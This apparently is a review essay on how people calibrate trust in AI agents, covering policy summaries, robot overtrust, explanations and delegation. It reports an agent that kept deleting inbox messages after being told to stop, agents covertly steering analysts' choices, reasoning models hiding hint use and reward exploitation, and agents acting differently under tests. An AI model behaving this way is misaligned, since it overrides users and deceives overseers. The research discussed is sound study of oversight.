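| Customer smells gas | 10, −90, −90, −90 | 100 | 75 |

The complaint scores as high as the gas leak on the first measure because one of the four replies would be disastrous. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness. When an agent has many options, there is nearly always a terrible one that it would never consider.

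They tested their clips with three Pac-Man players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people saw summaries of two players at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning ten cents whenever they picked the better one. With highlights, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high as with clips from the beginning of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best player, which looked reckless because it took risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of the program that avoided showing similar situations twice further improved people's choices in the hardest comparison.

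People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. When they compared the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games, highlights made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Huang and colleagues asked 60 people to judge two neural networks that steered a car along a simulated highway. One had trained for more than three times as long as the other. They crashed about equally often (once every 700 and 640 time steps), but the less-trained network failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Some participants saw ten critical states for each network, some saw a minute of driving, and the rest saw how the networks acted in random situations. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take over the steering in a series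 of new situations. Only those who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take over from the less-trained network. They also trusted it less, but that difference wasn't significant. Nobody had to take the wheel in real time, so the study doesn't show whether people would have intervened soon enough.

An earlier study by the same team, with 72 people, used deliberately flawed sets of critical states from the video game Pong. People who saw the program move its paddle the wrong way trusted it much less. Another set left out an important situation, which implied that the program had not learned that the situation mattered. This didn't significantly lower people's trust, although there were weak signs that they became more willing to take control.

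This is a serious problem, because both methods depend on the agent's estimates of what matters. If the email agent has never learned that a smell of gas is an emergency, it will give all four replies similar values, and the message won't appear in the summary. The manager would have to notice that it was missing, and people seem to be bad at noticing omissions. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents. The manager could also write her own list of emergencies and check how the agent handles each one.

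It is also unclear how well these methods would work for an agent that writes emails. Huang and colleagues offer a version that doesn't need value estimates, in which a state counts as critical if the agent nearly always picks from the same few actions. But they trained their networks to act as randomly as possible whenever the choice made little difference. Without such training, an agent may behave consistently for trivial reasons. For example, the email agent might end every message with "Kind regards", and the method would wrongly count the ending as critical.

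Later research has adapted the summaries to what the viewer wants to know. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) showed people the situations in which two agents would act differently, which helped them identify the better agent more than separate highlights did. The manager could use the same idea after an update by reading only the messages to which the old and new versions would reply differently. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people fill in the rest of an agent's behaviour differently in different contexts. They may infer its goal and work out what that goal would require, or expect it to repeat what it did in similar situations. A summary can work better if its designers know which method viewers will use. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared text summaries with video highlights by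 asking people to match each summary to a video of the agent it described. This is a better test than asking people which summary they like, because it has a right answer.

### From a few answers to untested tasks

Even a well-chosen summary covers only a small part of what an agent might do, so people have to generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments about questions from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

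For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were partly predictable with a statistical model. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people who saw an AI model answer a simple question about colours correctly were unlikely to change their minds about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question. They were more likely to do so if it got the colour question wrong.

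This is a sensible way to judge people, because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do university physics can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic. But Vafa and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model from 2023, could work out the marginal propensity to consume from a description of someone's income and spending, yet got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also tracked one footballer through a series of position changes, but failed to track another in an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

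Because of this, an agent with more abilities can give worse results in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is better by any fixed test. But after a few questions, a user may conclude that the first can do arithmetic and the second can do mathematics in general. She would then give the first model only arithmetic, and all its answers would be right. If she gave the second equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers would be wrong.

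To test whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with what people would have expected. They scored each expectation as

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it would. The first part rewards confidence in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger α gives more weight to doubt, and represents someone who will rely on the model only if she is more than α / (1 + α) sure that it is right. With α = 1 she needs to be 50% sure, and with α = 99 she needs to be 99% sure.

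After the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people deciding which tasks to delegate. Each expectation was also based on a single observed answer, while the manager has seen hundreds. Today's models would get far more of these questions right, so the ranking is out of date. But the argument still applies to any agent that fails where people don't expect it to. If the email agent explains a pressure valve correctly, the manager should not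 take this as evidence that it can add up an invoice, and she has to check some invoices to find out.

### Following a robot after watching it fail

People also have to act on what they have seen. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would still follow a robot that had just made mistakes in front of them. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some of the volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. The volunteers then closed the conference room door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled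 the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it get lost. The researchers also ran trials with worse failures. In one, the robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left through the marked exit.

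The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency, and that people assume such machines know more than they do. Other explanations are less alarming. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room can still have the right evacuation route stored in it, and this robot's label suggested that it was meant for evacuations. The volunteers also knew that they were in a study, even if they didn't know what it was about. They may have trusted the experimenters not to let a robot lead them into a fire, in which case the experiment is evidence of trust in the experimenters as much as trust in robots.

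The result also contrasts with simulations by some of the same researchers, in which people lost a significant amount of trust in a robot guide after a single failure (Robinette and Wagner, 2015, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may make people rely on a robot more, partly because relying on it lets them pass on some of the responsibility. This is plausible, but the staged fire differed from the simulations in other ways, such as having a physical robot in the hallway.

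No independent team appears to have replicated the staged fire with a robot that fails first. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which presents the 2016 experiment as its team's own earlier work, says that many factors remain unexplored. It uses virtual reality because it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot again led people to a room and then, after a smoke alarm, towards a distant and unfamiliar exit. But the robot made no mistake beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether people would ignore one. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which people could follow either the robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most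 followed the crowd. People's readiness to follow a robot may therefore depend heavily on whether anyone else is there to follow.

### Rare failures and hidden motives

Even an attentive observer can miss rare failures by chance. If the email agent makes a serious mistake in one reply out of a thousand, and the manager reads 200 replies, there is an 82% chance that she won't find any (0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82). If the firm sends 20,000 replies a year, about 20 of them will contain such a mistake. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 replies.

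A longer record helps, but it doesn't show where the remaining failures are. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven more than a million miles without an accident. A passenger who knows this still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle. Critical states can help find those situations, but a viewer who sees only critical states can't tell how often they occur. The manager needs a random sample of replies to estimate how often the agent fails, and a selection of difficult ones to find out how it fails.

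More observations don't necessarily reveal hidden motives. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor designed the agent to push expensive service plans. She watches it recommend a plan to a customer with an old boiler. An honest agent would do that too, so by Bayes' rule her estimate stays at 10%, even after a hundred customers like this one.

She learns more from a customer with a new boiler under warranty, for whom the plan would be a waste of money. Say an honest agent would recommend it by mistake 5% of the time and a pushy one 80% of the time. If she sees the agent recommend it, the probability that it is pushy rises to

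(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

A second case would raise it to 97% if an honest agent's mistakes were independent, but they may not be. An agent that always misreads warranty dates would recommend the plan to all these customers without intending to sell more. Jones and colleagues' students had similar trouble telling error from deception. To distinguish them, the manager needs a case in which error and deception would lead to different replies. She could write a test email that plainly states that the boiler is under warranty until 2030. If the agent still recommends the plan, misread dates are probably not the reason. However, an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so good behaviour is weaker evidence when the test is easy to recognise.

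## Do an agent's explanations make trust better founded?

If the email agent recommends a service plan to a customer whose new boiler is under warranty, the manager at the plumbing firm can also ask it why. It might answer that it misread the date, that the plan covers parts the warranty doesn't, or that the vendor wants every customer to hear about the plan. Each answer, if true, would justify a different amount of trust. But an agent that writes well can give a convincing reason for almost anything it has done, whether or not that reason is true.

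An agent's explanations make a person's trust better founded if they help the person trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong. Raising trust overall is much easier, and many studies have measured only that.

### What an explanation can convey

Suppose the agent quotes $480 to replace a pressure valve. It could explain the quote in several ways, and some are much easier to check than others:

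| What it conveys | What the agent might write | How the manager could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The job takes two hours because the valve is behind the boiler | Ask a plumber |
| Confidence | This price is 80% likely to be right | Count how many of the quotes marked 80% were right |
| Sources | The valve costs $190 on page 12 of the March price list | Look at page 12 |
| Limits | I have no prices for evening work | Send it an evening job |
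| Values | Where two prices were possible, I chose the one that was fairer to the customer | Compare many quotes where two prices were possible |

She can check the source in a minute, but she needs dozens of quotes to check the confidence or the values.

Explanations about values are meant to show an agent's integrity. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories on a plate of food with an agent's help. Depending on the group, the agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities, transparency about how it reached its estimate, or fairness, by pointing out possible biases in its data or algorithm. People's trust was appropriate most often with the fairness explanations. But the trust they reported grew and recovered best with the honesty explanations, so a designer relying only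 on trust ratings would have chosen an explanation that led to appropriate trust less often.

Research on explainable AI usually sorts explanations by form instead. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes three common forms. A feature attribution shows which parts of the input counted for or against a result, as Schemmer and colleagues' highlighted words did. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "with a newer boiler, the quote would have been $410". An example-based explanation shows similar cases.

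Some models, such as a formula that adds up a few weighted numbers, are simple enough to read directly. For others, a separate method produces an explanation afterwards, for instance by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. That explanation is an estimate of how the model works, so it can be wrong even when the model's output is correct.

### From a planning model to sentences

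Some robots plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a task in which the robot can't observe the true situation. The model lists the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of what each action will lead to and what the sensors will register in each situation, and a reward or penalty for each outcome. A program can produce explanations almost directly from this information.

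In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) generated explanations by filling sentence templates with information from such a model. Their simulated robot scouted buildings for a human teammate, who had to decide whether to put on protective gear before going in.

Say that 30% of the buildings are dangerous. The robot's chemical sensor misses the danger 20% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings. In this building, it detects nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger is then

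(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.087

To decide what to recommend, the robot also needs to compare the time lost with and without the gear. If putting on the gear takes three minutes and an injury counts as 30 lost minutes, going in unprotected loses 0.087 × 30 = 2.6 minutes on average. That is less than three, so the robot recommends going in without the gear.

The robot can state each part of this calculation in a sentence. The sensor reading becomes "I have detected no dangerous chemicals", and the probability becomes "I am 91% confident that the building is safe". A template for the time lost to an injury could add "I have counted an injury as 30 lost minutes". The teammate would probably want to know this most, because if an injury counted as 60 minutes, the expected loss would be 5.2 minutes and the robot would recommend the gear, with the same confidence that the building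 is safe.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a robot's explanations improved the team's performance, people's trust and their understanding of the robot's decisions, and the results varied with the explanations' content. Since performance improved too, people probably did not trust the robot more just because it talked more.

Sentences like these accurately describe the robot's calculation, but the calculation can rest on false assumptions. If the sensor has deteriorated and now misses the danger 80% of the time, the true probability of danger is about 28%, but the robot will still report 9% because its model uses the old miss rate. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't even have an explicit list of probabilities and costs on which to base an explanation.

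### Explaining what several agents did

When several agents act at once, each one's behaviour may depend on the others. Suppose a self-driving car brakes near a cyclist and a van, and a passenger wants to know why. A simulator can replay the scene with both present, then without the cyclist, then without the van. If the car brakes in 19 of 20 replays with both present, 18 of 20 without the cyclist and 2 of 20 without the van, the van was the main reason.

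*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar et al., 2025) automates this kind of questioning. A language model generates queries for a traffic simulator, such as what would happen if one vehicle acted differently or were absent. It uses the results to generate more queries over several rounds, then writes an explanation. Because the simulator reruns the whole scene, the other vehicles can react to the change. Without the van, for example, the car behind might try to overtake, which would give the first car a new reason to brake.

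Removing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If the van and a red light were each enough to make the car brake, it would still brake if only one were removed, and the passenger might conclude that neither mattered. The simulator has to remove both to show that they did. The explanations also depend on how well the simulator predicts what the other drivers would have done.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested the method on ten driving scenarios, partly by checking whether another language model could use the explanation to predict the vehicles' goals and actions. This is a good test of understanding, but because the reader was a model, the results don't show how much passengers would learn.

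The plumbing firm could do something similar without a simulator. If the email agent offers a customer the wrong day, someone can rerun it with a corrected message from the scheduling agent. If the email agent then offers the right day, the message caused the error, so the manager has no reason to trust the email agent less with dates.

### Effects on trust and performance

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, partly so that users could "appropriately trust" AI systems. Many researchers have assumed, more simply, that explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined studies of this link and found it weak.

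The review covered computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. A search of three databases returned 1,305 results. Excluding studies that used incorrect statistical methods or didn't report the main statistics, such as sample size, reliability and correlations, left 90. Most were about AI systems that classify or predict, not generative AI.

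The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the paper's text), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The abstract calls this correlation moderate, but it is weak on the paper's own scale. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The results also differed a lot between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The paper estimates that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4, depending on the system and its users. A designer therefore can't use the average of 0.2 to predict whether explanations will raise trust in a particular agent.

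The correlation also may not mean that explanations increase trust. If the same people rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may give it high marks for both. And people may trust a system for other reasons even when they value its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for working out their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had made it.

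More importantly, a higher correlation wouldn't necessarily be better, because an explanation that exposes a bad agent should lower people's trust in it. Atf and Lewis draw on a distinction between *trust enforcement*, which uses selected information to make people trust a system, and *trust empowerment*, which gives people what they need to decide for themselves. Both can raise trust ratings, so researchers can't use the ratings to distinguish them.

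Haag's meta-analysis addresses the question more directly by examining how well people perform. It includes 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options, and covers the three forms of explanation described above. One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compares people who had an AI's advice and explanations with people who had no help. Another, with 7,706 participants, compares people who had both advice and explanations with people who had only the advice.

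People did better with advice and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with advice alone. The comparison with advice alone is the fairer test of explanations. Say the manager sorts 70% of messages correctly by herself, 80% when she sees the agent's answer, and 81% when she also sees its reasons. Advice with explanations raises her accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the explanations add only one of those points.

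Even the small gain may be overstated, because Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. The form of explanation made no significant difference by itself. People may still perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task, an idea Haag discusses. For example, a list of similar cases may help the manager recognise an emergency but not check a price. If so, comparing forms across all tasks would average out the difference.

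Individual studies suggest why explanations may have both good and bad effects. Haag cites Wang and colleagues (2019) for the idea that explanations can make people reconsider their first guess, and Bauer and colleagues (2023) for evidence that explanations can make people weigh the available information differently and decide worse.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

These mixed results may depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of working through a task against those of simply accepting the AI's answer. On this view, explanations reduce overreliance when they make the answer easier to check.

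The reasoning is easy to see with the manager's quotes. She gains from checking one if

cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of the error

Suppose 5% of the agent's quotes are wrong and a wrong quote costs the firm $200. An unchecked quote then costs $10 on average. If the user would need half an hour to work out the price herself, and her time is worth $30 an hour, checking costs $15, so she is better off accepting the quote. If the agent points to the right lines in the price list, she can check the quote in two minutes for $1, and checking becomes worthwhile. A long paragraph about the agent's careful approach to pricing would leave the cost of checking at $15, or slightly more if she reads it.

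Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Mazes are a particularly favourable case because anyone can see whether a drawn path runs into a wall. Few of the manager's decisions are as easy to check.

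The account also fits some of the weaker results. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighted words did little to help people judge hotel reviews, probably because knowing that "luxurious" influenced the AI doesn't tell anyone whether the reviewer really stayed at the hotel. The account fits Haag's finding that no form of explanation was clearly better too, since the same form can make checking easy in one task and leave it difficult in another.

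But the account could explain almost any disappointing result after the fact, because one can always say checking still took too much effort. A stricter test would be to measure how long people need to check an answer with each kind of explanation, and then predict from those times which kind will reduce overreliance. The account also assumes there is something to check. When an agent recommends one of several reasonable options, even a careful person may find no error.

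### Honest arguments for either side

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports what happened when an agent argued for one of two reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the study. The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, estimating from data what effect something has had.

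Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised advice for its members, and had to recommend whether to extend the advice to all farms or discontinue it. On the way they had to make four decisions about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | Options |
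|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each dollar of operating costs, or crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels of productivity, or compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the programme, or roll it out |

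For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

They chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method. This doesn't mean that the agent changed their minds 86% of the time, because the coin would have matched their own preference in about half of the cases anyway. If the agent settled a share *d* of the decisions and had no influence on the rest, then

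agreement = *d* + (1 − *d*) / 2

With agreement at 0.86, *d* is 0.72. This matches the study's main result, that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

In many cases, the analyst probably had no settled opinion for the agent to change. In 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even among people who had already chosen, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

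The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the final recommendation depended on the earlier choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the four coin flips about method, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If this result holds up, an agent could largely determine a conclusion without arguing for it.

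Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither experience nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from its influence.

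Both options were defensible, so this wasn't overreliance in the usual sense. Nobody could count an analyst's choice as a mistake, so nobody could calculate Schemmer's two rates. The analysts also had good reason to rely on the agent in general. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

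Analysts who take advice from the same agent can lose their independent judgment. Suppose a ministry asks ten analysts whether a programme works, and nine of them agree. Their agreement is strong evidence if each analyst chose their own methods, but not if the same agent suggested the same methods to all of them. This can happen even when the agent has no hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that in a separate test, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

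The experiment also shows that people learn little about the alternatives from a good argument for one option. Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent could make an honest case for either side, so the fact that it argued for one option was no evidence that the option was better. An analyst also needed to hear the best case for the other option, or at least why a competent colleague might choose it, but the agent rarely offered this unprompted.

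However, the study doesn't establish that the arguments persuaded people. It varied which option the agent favoured, not whether the agent gave reasons, so some analysts may have accepted the first reasonable suggestion to save time. Herdagdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether people were persuaded or just went along. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded many more people than one-line hints did, which suggests that arguments usually help persuade people.

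The study used only one task, with artificial data about a field the analysts didn't know. Almost a third of them had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun. The 72-point effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but it could well be smaller for experts working on a subject they have studied for years.

People can be just as easy to steer when one option really is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Advisors secretly aiming to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five to eight times. In the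 financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people called the two misleading advisors helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. The people who were misled relied on the AI too much, but they would have had trouble telling its advice from good advice.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The analysts' justifications mostly left out the AI agent that had influenced them. This omission may be honest, because people defending a statistical method don't normally say who suggested it. But experts can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices that estate agents and students saw. The prices influenced the experienced estate agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

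AI models have a similar problem. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The answer may depend on something the chain of thought doesn't mention, even though the text looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when the researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. If this happens much more often than the model would change its answer by chance, the hint must be having an effect. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The model may write that it chose C because of the professor's opinion, or it may argue for C without mentioning the professor.

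Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the results. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20%. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but this improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored, their reasoning didn't reveal it. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

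Newer work examines the models' internal activity. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from this activity. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. These probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a second language model that could read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than that second model. Much of the information about what the model would do was therefore available before it wrote any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

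*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites two studies from 2025 that found stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without the intermediate steps. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which the written steps affected answers more when the problem required more computation and when developers had trained the model for reasoning. Hints are therefore a hard test of faithfulness, and the low disclosure rates don't apply to every use of a model.

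The manager doesn't need a faithful explanation to check one quote, because she can compare the quote with the price list, whether or not the agent used it. But if she is deciding whether to let the agent send quotes by itself, she has to predict what it will do with other customers. For that she needs to know its real reasons, as Jacovi and colleagues' idea of intrinsic trust requires.

A user can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it mentions and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose the agent gives an angry customer a discount and explains that the customer has been with the firm for ten years. The user takes 20 similar complaints and makes two altered copies of each, one from a new customer and one in a polite tone. If the agent offers a discount in 18 of the originals, 17 of the copies from new customers and 3 of the polite copies, the discounts depend on anger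 and hardly at all on loyalty. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, and if the agent keeps answering complaints by itself, the firm will be rewarding customers for being angry.

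## How much freedom do people give agents that act for them?

While the email agent only drafts replies, the manager at the plumbing firm can catch its mistakes before they reach customers. Suppose it makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 replies and she catches 15 of them, so 5 reach customers. Once she lets it send replies itself, all 20 reach customers, and she finds out afterwards, if at all. She can fix some of them, such as a wrong appointment, with a phone call, but she can't take back an email that gave one customer's address to another.

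A person who delegates to an agent may also be unable to stop it in time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Unlike someone taking advice, who can judge each answer before using it, a person who delegates has to make many of these judgments in advance, by deciding what the agent may do without asking and how often she will check.

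### Permissions as a measure of trust

Researchers can therefore measure trust by how much people delegate. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) uses a three-step scale: rejecting the AI's output, using it after an independent check, and delegating fully. But its participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, chose what they would do with a similar future task, so their answers measure intentions. The permissions people actually grant are a closer measure of reliance than these answers.

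Permissions are an imperfect sign of trust too. In Mayer's model, people act on trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive, so the manager might give the agent more freedom because she trusts it more or because less can go wrong. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% were more likely to grant a request if the agent was working in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. Fewer (57%) were more likely to grant one because they trusted the tool or its vendor. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files, but 69% were less willing to let it delete them, and 56% would never give it full control of the system.

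People sometimes give agents freedom for reasons other than trust or low risk. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some code, said they read none of it, tested that it worked and shipped it. Another let the agent run and hoped for the best.

### What experienced users do

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Anthropic, which sells one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval of every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%.

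More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The study didn't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments, so it is unclear whether this supervision is better targeted. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, and only 32% were to supply missing context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry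 on alone. The news site The Decoder sums up the result less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Habit could also explain the rise in automatic approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar ones.

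Or the tasks may have changed, since experienced users probably give the agent longer and harder jobs. Such jobs make step-by-step approval less practical and need more correction. In separate data on agents its customers had built, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The default setting may matter too, since some people might have wanted automatic approval from the start but only later learned how to turn it on.

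The figures could rise without anyone changing their behaviour if the keenest users are more likely to stay. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 200 always approve everything automatically and 800 never do. If 160 of the first group and 240 of the second remain after 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. The approval and interruption figures cover only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day.

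*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over time on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had probably not just become more lenient in general.

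Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because reviewers with good reasons to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because a sensible person checks a proven agent less often, as the trusting player in Han and colleagues' game does, and better code attracts fewer comments however closely someone reads it. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Their result can't be explained by sceptical reviewers dropping out, but it is unclear whether the reviewers were right to approve more.

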